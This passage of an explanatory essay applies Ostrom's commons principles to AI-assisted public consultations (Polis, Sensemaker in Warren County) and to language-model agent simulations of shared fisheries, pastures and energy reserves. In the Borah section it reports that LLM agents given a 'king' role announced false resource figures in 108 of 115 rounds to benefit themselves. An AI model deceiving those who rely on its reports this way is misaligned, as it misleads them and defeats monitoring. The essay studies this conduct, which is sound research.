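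Wikimedia's volunteers face a related question about the companies that train models on their work. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) favour a coordinated response in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, a white paper commissioned by Wikimedia's Swiss chapter. Bjork-James reports that the researcher Brent Hecht goes further, arguing that Wikimedia should use its power to withhold content as leverage in negotiations with AI companies. Wikipedia's licence limits that power because it already allows anyone to reuse the text if they give credit.

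### From Polis votes to public decisions

When a public authority runs a consultation, residents may control neither the tool nor the decision. There are several examples from Polis, the platform that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements.

Its best-known use was in Taiwan, where volunteers and government officials set up a consultation process called vTaiwan in 2014. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* describes the platform as particularly successful there. In 2015, vTaiwan asked the public how the government should regulate Uber. People interpreted the voting results and discussed them with officials, Uber and taxi drivers at a public meeting. The government had no legal duty to follow the results, but the next year it introduced rules that reflected several points of agreement, such as allowing taxis to work through apps if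 their drivers were properly licensed.

Bowling Green, a city in Warren County, Kentucky, has used Polis twice. In 2018, about 2,000 of its 65,000 residents took part in a conversation promoted by the local newspaper. *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*, a short account by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, reports that residents then used the results to press officials to act on points of agreement. It does not name a decision that changed.

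The county's elected head, Doug Gorman, who was planning for rapid population growth, backed the second conversation. He had convened about 100 local leaders and wanted them to seek other people's views. Jigsaw, a technology unit at Google, then approached him with its new AI tool, Sensemaker, according to PBS. The county's website asked one open question about what people wanted to see in their community over the next 25 years. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents’ ideas* explains that anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could answer it between 14 February and 17 March 2025.

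The public results page, *We Asked. You answered*, lists 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes. Participants submitted 3,940 ideas, according to Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*, so the average participant voted on about 131 ideas, or 3% of them. Participation was still far broader than at an ordinary public meeting on these subjects, which Gorman said would attract 23 people. But a figure such as 80% support describes only the people who saw and voted on an idea, and they may not be typical of all participants, let alone of the county.

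Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini model, sorted the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and reported how much people agreed about each. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* estimates that the tool saved an average of 28 days of work. If that is right, the county depended only modestly on Google. Without Sensemaker, it would still have had the ideas and votes, which came through the open-source Polis, and staff could have written a report about a month later. The same page, which is marketing material, states that 83% of residents surveyed expected the AI report to lead to a better plan, but this does not show whether it did.

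The county did not have to carry out any of the ideas. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes the wider initiative's task as identifying shared priorities and recommending projects. Planners have arranged the results under the headings of the official comprehensive plan and marked where residents agreed or were divided. Reusing the riverfront, for example, had more than 80% support, which Gorman welcomed in the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*. The residents' votes influenced what planners considered, but public bodies kept the power to approve and pay for projects.

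Those bodies can reach decisions with very few votes. In June 2026, Bowling Green's city commission voted three to two against a six-month pause on data-centre activity (Autry, 2026, *Bowling Green leaders consider data center regulations, reject moratorium*). The vote shows how far removed the county's Polis consultation was from decision-making. The county ran the consultation, but the city has a separate government, and each would have to act on the results within its own powers. The vote does not show that officials ignored the Polis process, because the proposed pause was not part of it.

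The conversation also inspired a national project, We the People. Its organisers are Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project*. The pollster Scott Rasmussen wanted to use the same platform to ask about America's future. Around 2,500 randomly chosen people, five from each congressional district, took part from September 2025, according to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*. Neither organiser makes public policy, so the results can affect a decision only if an elected body chooses to use them.

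Five people per district are enough to include every part of the country but too few to show what each district wants. If 60% of a district's residents support an idea, a random group of five will have a majority against it almost a third of the time.

### How a pooled summary can hide local majorities

A summary of everybody's views can still hide what a district wants. Suppose a town with one large district and two small ones asks whether people want a bicycle lane.

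| District | Residents | In favour | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Small, first | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Small, second | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Whole town | 1,400 | 420 | 30% |

Large majorities in two of the three districts want the lane, but only 30% of all residents do. An AI that pools the responses might reasonably write that most people oppose it. That summary would count the responses correctly but leave out where the supporters live.

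A layered process would first produce a summary for each district and then combine the three summaries. To preserve the difference, the layers have to follow the lines along which people disagree. Suppose the town used tables of ten, as in the proposal for the Habermas Machine. If it assigned residents to tables at random, only about seven of the 140 tables would have a majority for the lane. If each table came from a single district, about 39 would, nearly all of them in the small districts, even though the number of layers would be the same.

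Layers also lose information. If each district reports only a yes or no to the town, the town learns that the lane won in two of three districts, but not that 980 of its 1,400 residents don't want it. The result leaves out the 100 supporters in the large district and the 40 opponents in each small one. The lane would still win two districts to one if it had 101 supporters in each small district and none in the large one, which is only 14% of the town. Redrawing the map can change the result too. If the town split the large district into five districts of 200, each still mostly opposed, the lane would win in only two of seven.

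Reasons can also disappear. People in the large district might oppose the lane because it would remove parking outside a clinic, and a different route would satisfy them. If their district's summary mentions only the opposition, a model that combines the three summaries cannot recover the reason. The town could avoid much of this loss by including in each summary the number of people on each side and their main reasons, and by keeping the original comments available.

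In Ostrom's nested enterprises, each layer has the authority to make and enforce rules, which a layered summary does not provide. If the lane would run only through the two small districts, they could decide on it themselves and pay for it from their own budgets. The town would decide only if the route crossed the large district or used shared money. An AI summary can inform a decision at the right level, but it cannot give a district power that the town has kept.

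### How much nesting matters

The example shows how pooling can go wrong, but it doesn't show that groups organised in layers do better, and the field studies support that claim only weakly. Nested enterprises had the weakest link to success of all the features Cox and colleagues examined, and the link for respect for the right to organise was only slightly stronger.

Coders' trouble recognising nesting is one reason to expect a weak result even if nesting is useful. Another is that nesting should matter only where a resource is part of a larger system, so including an isolated pond among the cases would dilute the effect. But if the principle applies only in some places, researchers need a way to identify those places before they know how the groups fared.

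The AI cases do not strengthen the statistical evidence. Prompt Commons has layers in its design but not in practice, and the Polis consultations were not designed to compare a layered process with a pooled one. Cities could make that comparison cheaply by randomly assigning officials a pooled or layered summary of the same comments and recording whether the officials notice local majorities.

### Is political will enough?

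A sceptic could explain all these results without Ostrom, by arguing that a consultation counts when powerful people want it to and that the software and its layers make little difference. Bowling Green fits this explanation well. The city used the same platform in 2018 and 2025, but the results that entered official planning came from the 2025 consultation, which the county's head had backed from the start. The comparison is loose, because the 2025 consultation also had about four times as many participants and included an AI report. In Taiwan, too, officials helped set up the process before the public voted.

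Bargaining power explains the Wikipedia dispute better than political will does. The Foundation wanted to test the summaries, had prepared them and controlled the website, and no formal rule required the editors' permission. It stopped because Wikipedia could not function if a large number of its volunteers left. Residents who click "agree" on a planning website have much less bargaining power between elections.

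The seventh principle overlaps with political will, because officials who respect a group's right to decide are already showing that will. The principle could add durability, since an official's support can end with an election or an unwelcome result, while a rule that requires a council to vote on popular proposals stays in force until somebody repeals it. The Cambodian forest network had no such protection when the government banned its patrols.

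Neither Kentucky's consultation nor Taiwan's can separate the two explanations, because officials were free to accept the ideas they already liked. A county could test them by first having its leaders rate the ideas privately, before they see the votes. It would then choose half of the topics at random and promise that its governing body would vote publicly on every idea in those topics with at least 70% support. If leaders adopted their favourites and dropped the rest equally often in both halves, political will would be enough to explain the results. If more of the ideas that leaders had rated poorly were adopted in the half with the promise, the formal right to a decision would have made a difference.

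## Groups made up of AI agents

Researchers can test the effect of an institution by having several copies of a language model share a simulated lake. They run the game with and without the institution, and keep the resource, the starting conditions and the other instructions the same. Any difference in the results then comes from the institution or from chance, not from old friendships or quarrels. A county cannot make this comparison because it cannot hold the same consultation twice, once with a binding vote at the end and once without.

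### Ostrom's principles as a program

Such simulations are older than language models. *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) expresses six of the eight principles in the Event Calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change a situation over time. Such a program can specify which role has the power to allocate water, how much each agent may take, and what happens to an agent that takes more. The designers expected agents to break rules deliberately and by mistake.

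In tests by Pitt and colleagues, Ostrom's principles helped institutions last and keep their members. The researchers concluded that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions. This is a stronger claim than Ostrom made about human institutions, and it applies to agents whose behaviour the researchers had programmed. Powers, Ekárt and Lewis added evolutionary game theory to such models to study when members will put effort into maintaining an institution, which is part of group capacity.

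### The first language-model fisheries

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) replaced the programmed agents with language models. In their simulation, GovSim, five copies of one model share a lake that follows the same arithmetic as the five-person lake described earlier. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. In two other versions, they share a pasture or a river that their factories pollute. A run succeeds if the resource lasts 12 months.

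Most of the 15 models ruined the resource, many of them in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it in 8 of 15 runs. Poor foresight was part of the problem. Piatti and colleagues got much better results by adding one sentence to the agents' instructions, warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount (wording given in Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*). This helped the agents calculate the effects of their harvests but did not change their institutions. Conversation helped too, reducing overuse by 21%.

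In one test relevant to the membership principle, four GPT-4o agents had three months to reach an understanding before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of successful runs fell from 53% to 33%. In one run the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less, but they had no way to refuse it entry or expel it.

### Agents that write their own laws

The agents in GovSim could make promises but not binding rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave them that power in a new version called GovSim-SelfGovern. Each round has five steps:

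1. Five agents choose how much to fish.
2. They discuss the results and may propose laws, written as short Python programs.
3. Software tries out each law on a copy of the game, called a sandbox. It returns faulty laws to their authors, who get up to two attempts to repair them.
4. The agents see a summary of each working law and a preview of its effects, and vote. A majority passes it.
5. The law takes effect and runs again every round.

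A law can limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents, spend from a common treasury or remove a member. The agents therefore control the operational rules, but they cannot change the constitutional rules because Rehm fixed the voting procedure and the range of possible laws.

Every agent needs seven fish a round, or 35 for the group. An agent that falls short uses its savings, and if those run out it "starves" and leaves the game permanently. Rehm varied how much the lake could supply.

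| Scarcity | Most the lake can hold | Sustainable catch per round | Intact survival without laws | Intact survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | Falls to 65 | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Each percentage comes from 40 runs, five with each of eight models. "Intact survival" means the game lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. A group that voted out a member can still count as intact.

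Under abundance, 30 of the 40 groups with laws survived intact, compared with 21 of the 40 matched groups without them. In 12 pairs only the group with laws survived intact, and in three only the group without them did. If laws made no difference, a gap this large would arise about once in 28 comparisons (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, which made a chance finding more likely, and correcting for this raises p to .211. The gain is therefore suggestive at best, and under scarcity there was no significant gain.

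The result under abundance fits Ostrom's third principle, but enforcement is a simpler explanation. Nearly half of all proposals were catch limits, which the software enforced perfectly once they passed, while groups without laws could only make promises. A good limit written by an outsider might have worked just as well. Rehm did not include a group with such a limit, so the experiment cannot separate the benefits of making one's own rules from those of having rules enforced.

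### Laws the agents would not pass

When the lake can supply only 28 fish a round, it feeds four agents, so the group must remove a member, find food elsewhere or let somebody starve. The agents often proposed laws to remove members but seldom passed them. Across the three levels of scarcity, they proposed 2,171 laws of all kinds. They passed 35.4% of the catch limits and 23.4% of the welfare payments, but only 1.6% of the removals whose preview named the member who would leave. Other removals depended on a condition that had not yet occurred, such as a crisis, so their preview showed nobody leaving. The agents passed 7.1% of those.

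To find the cause, Rehm took one law from an earlier run and had models vote on versions that differed in when the removal happened and whether the ballot named the agent.

| When the removal happens | Approval if the ballot names the agent | Approval if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 8–9% | 15% |
| In a later round | 33% | 55% |

The largest difference in approval, 8% against 55%, reflects changes in both the timing of the removal and whether the ballot named the agent. Delay mattered more than anonymity. Postponing the removal raised approval by about 24 points when the ballot named the agent and by 40 when it did not. Naming mainly affected the vote of the agent at risk. When the removal was delayed, approval fell by 38.6 points if the law named the voter and by 5.5 points if it named another agent.

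Two-thirds of the agents' written reasons mentioned that the delayed law would remove somebody, so the agents had not simply misread it. Replacing the summary with the full code reduced approval of both the immediate and the delayed removal, but approval of the two still differed widely.

Rehm calls the vote the bottleneck, but there were good reasons to reject some of the laws. Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 proposed laws that named agents to remove would have expelled at least two, although a full lake could feed four. An overfished lake might have fed fewer. Abolishing the vote and letting a single agent enact laws did not significantly improve intact survival, which was 15.0%, compared with 2.5% under majority rule.

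Two other changes helped more. Letting the agents reason at length before proposing and voting raised intact survival to 27.5%, or 11 of 40 groups, though all 11 removed members. A treasury stocked with 100 fish also raised it to 27.5%, but ten of those 11 groups kept all five members. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the fish, and they almost stopped proposing removals. The treasury resembles the rules in Taos and Peru that guarantee every household some water in a drought.

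The treasury should have been enough for every group. If the lake is well kept, the group falls at most seven fish short each round, or 84 over the whole game. The 29 groups that failed must therefore have overfished, failed to share out the treasury in time, or both, so reluctance to expel a member cannot have been their only problem.

### Elections and shared norms

Two other studies vary how a group makes its rules. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim. Candidates publish a plan for the fishery, and the other agents vote. The winner's plan guides the harvest, but agents don't have to follow it. In 640 runs with 8 or 20 agents each, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total than groups without leaders, and their fish stocks lasted 128.6% longer.

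The larger catch under elected leaders may not be due to the elections. The researchers had instructed the candidates to care about the group to different degrees, while groups without leaders contained only agents with neutral instructions. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to speak truthfully, the average total catch was 118 without a leader and 179 with elected leaders. It was 221 with a permanent leader instructed to value the group's reward, and 101 with a permanent competitive leader. The leader's instructions mattered more than the method of selection. Elections are still useful to a group that does not know in advance which kind of leader it has, because the group can replace a bad one.

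Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, made the game harder by not telling agents how their actions would affect their earnings. Agents could see how some of the others had fared, pay to punish them, and vote each round on a shared norm, such as how hard to fish. The researchers then removed the information about others, the vote, or both. Out of a possible 50 rounds, groups lasted an average of 16 with neither, 18 with only the information, and 27 with only the vote. Groups with both lasted about 23 rounds, a figure inferred from the overall average.

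This is better support for the third principle, because no leader's instructions could explain the difference the vote made. The vote's benefit depended on the model. With only the vote, GPT-4o groups lasted 17 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32. Seeing others' results could do harm, because agents sometimes imitated whoever had profited from overfishing. Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment only in a simpler simulation without language models, where cooperation then collapsed sooner.

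### Size, power and scarcity

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied group size. They told three models to write strategies that favoured either the group or the agent itself, then turn them into code. The programs played a 20-round common-pool game anonymously, without talking. Simulated users copied the model and instruction of anyone who earned more.

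In groups of four, the population's welfare ended up 91% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of 64 it ended up 15% of the way, and selfish instructions had largely taken over. Hardin's fraction helps to explain the difference, because a member of a group of 64 bears only a sixty-fourth of the damage it does. But when every program followed a group-minded instruction, two of the three models did well even in groups of 256. The results favour small groups, which is one reason to organise a large system in layers, but Willis and colleagues did not test this.

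In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent power over the others. Four agents share a pool worth $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round up to that limit. A "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that remains. In a third version, only the king knows the size of the pool and announces it to the rest. Compared with groups of equals, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who made the announcements. In the six models examined for honesty, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds.

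The king's unlimited right to take violates several of Ostrom's principles, because no rule limits the king and nobody can add one. The announcements come closer to testing the principle of accountable monitoring on its own, since the only monitor profits from deceiving the users. The announcements made things worse, but most of the damage occurred without them.

Borah's groups of equals also show how much the design of a game matters. GPT-4o preserved the pool in every run, but it had done so only about half the time in GovSim, even though its agents could talk in that game. In Borah's game, an agent that takes another $3 gains $1 but loses 75 cents from its share of what remains, so its net gain is only 25 cents, whereas an agent in GovSim keeps everything it catches.

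In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested how four AI agents use a shared energy supply without institutions. They told the agents to keep their own electricity running for 24 rounds. The agents could not communicate, make rules or see what the others took. Over 180 runs, the researchers mainly varied how quickly the reserve refilled.

The reserve stayed healthy when its fastest refill rate was at least the 11 kilowatt-hours that the group needed each round. When the group needed 20% more than that rate, the reserve was on average 39–58% below the level at which it refilled fastest. The agents could have avoided this by switching off some of their flexible demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's, but would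 deplete it at 90%. The agents behaved like the less patient users. Agents therefore most need an institution when resources are scarce, which is also when the laws in Rehm's fishery failed to help.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Closest principle | Could agents talk? | Longest game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehm | The power to pass laws | Users help change the rules | Yes | 12 rounds |
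| Faulkner and colleagues | How the group got a leader | Users help change the rules | Yes | 6 rounds |
| Gupta and colleagues | Votes on norms; information about others | Users help change the rules | Only through proposals | 50 rounds |
| Willis and colleagues | Group size | Nested enterprises, indirectly | No | 20 rounds |
| Borah | One agent's power and information | Fair limits; accountable monitors | No | 12 rounds |
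| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | How fast the reserve refilled | None; no institutions present | No | 24 rounds |

None of these experiments compared graduated sanctions with harsh ones, gave language-model agents a way to appeal, or had an outside authority overrule them.

### What carries over to people

An agent that starves in Rehm's fishery stops receiving turns. It has no family to feed and no neighbours to face next year, so it lacks a fisher's reasons for restraint. The ethical concerns that agents state also predict their votes poorly. In a related test, they reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of the ballots, whether or not they were likely to approve a removal.

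The agents' choices depended heavily on how their instructions were worded. Under fatal scarcity, agents approved their own removal 34% of the time when nothing was added to the instructions. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about self-interest instead lowered it to 2.5%. People respond to wording too, but a farmer would be unlikely to agree to give up the family's water because of one sentence on the ballot. Some changes in wording have little effect on agents. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two models, the results barely changed.

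The agents' behavior may also reflect their models' training text, which probably includes Ostrom's work, Hardin's essay and reports of many laboratory games. Gupta and colleagues warn that a model may retrieve a cooperative strategy from training instead of working one out, which is why they hid the link between actions and earnings. If agents propose catch limits because their models were trained on Ostrom's work, their success is not independent evidence that Ostrom was right. A stricter test would use a lake where the usual advice is wrong, perhaps because crowded fish stop breeding unless the users catch a lot of them. Agents that still proposed low limits would be repeating advice from training.

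Five copies of one model are not five independent people, and 40 runs with eight models are closer to eight cases than to 40 communities. In the first round of Borah's game, the average king took between $12.60 and $72.60, depending on the model. Human kings in an earlier experiment with 19 groups took $18.16, close to GPT-4o's $17.40. But the human game lasted one round, so the human kings had no future harvest to protect and may have held back for different reasons than GPT-4o. Borah's comparison of the peasants is unusable because it has three people who could take at most $30 each leaving only $13.41 of the $120, when at least $30 must have remained.

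For human groups, the simulations are mainly a source of ideas to test. Their evidence that talking and self-made rules help adds little to what older laboratory games found with people. The effect of delay is a more useful idea to test. Researchers could ask human players to vote on a rule that excludes a member from the game, either now or in a later round, with or without naming the member. If people also approved the delayed version far more often, an association would have reason to look closely at any rule whose harshest effects come later.

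### Agents as future members

The evidence bears more directly on how AI agents would behave as members. Some people already let agents deliberate for them, as on Habermolt, and agents could one day bargain over water or electricity. In such groups, sensitivity to wording is a property of the group itself. A supplier could change the outcome of a vote by adding one sentence to every agent's instructions, without changing the group's rules. Rules about who controls those instructions would belong among the constitutional rules, along with rules about who may vote.

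The preview in Rehm's fishery showed what a law would do in the current round, so it left out removals that depended on a later crisis. As a precaution, groups that let agents vote on rules could test each proposed law against a bad year as well as the present one, and list everyone who would lose access. Agents might still decide badly, since they also reject removals that might save the group, but the people they represent could see what they were agreeing to.

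Even as evidence about AI members, the experiments go out of date quickly. Many used small, cheap models, and results from 2024 are already weak evidence about current models. The groups also contained no people. In a mixed association, people might correct an agent that overfished, or they might stop attending because the agents were already managing the resource. None of the experiments with language models removed a group's laws or leader partway through to test whether the members could replace them.
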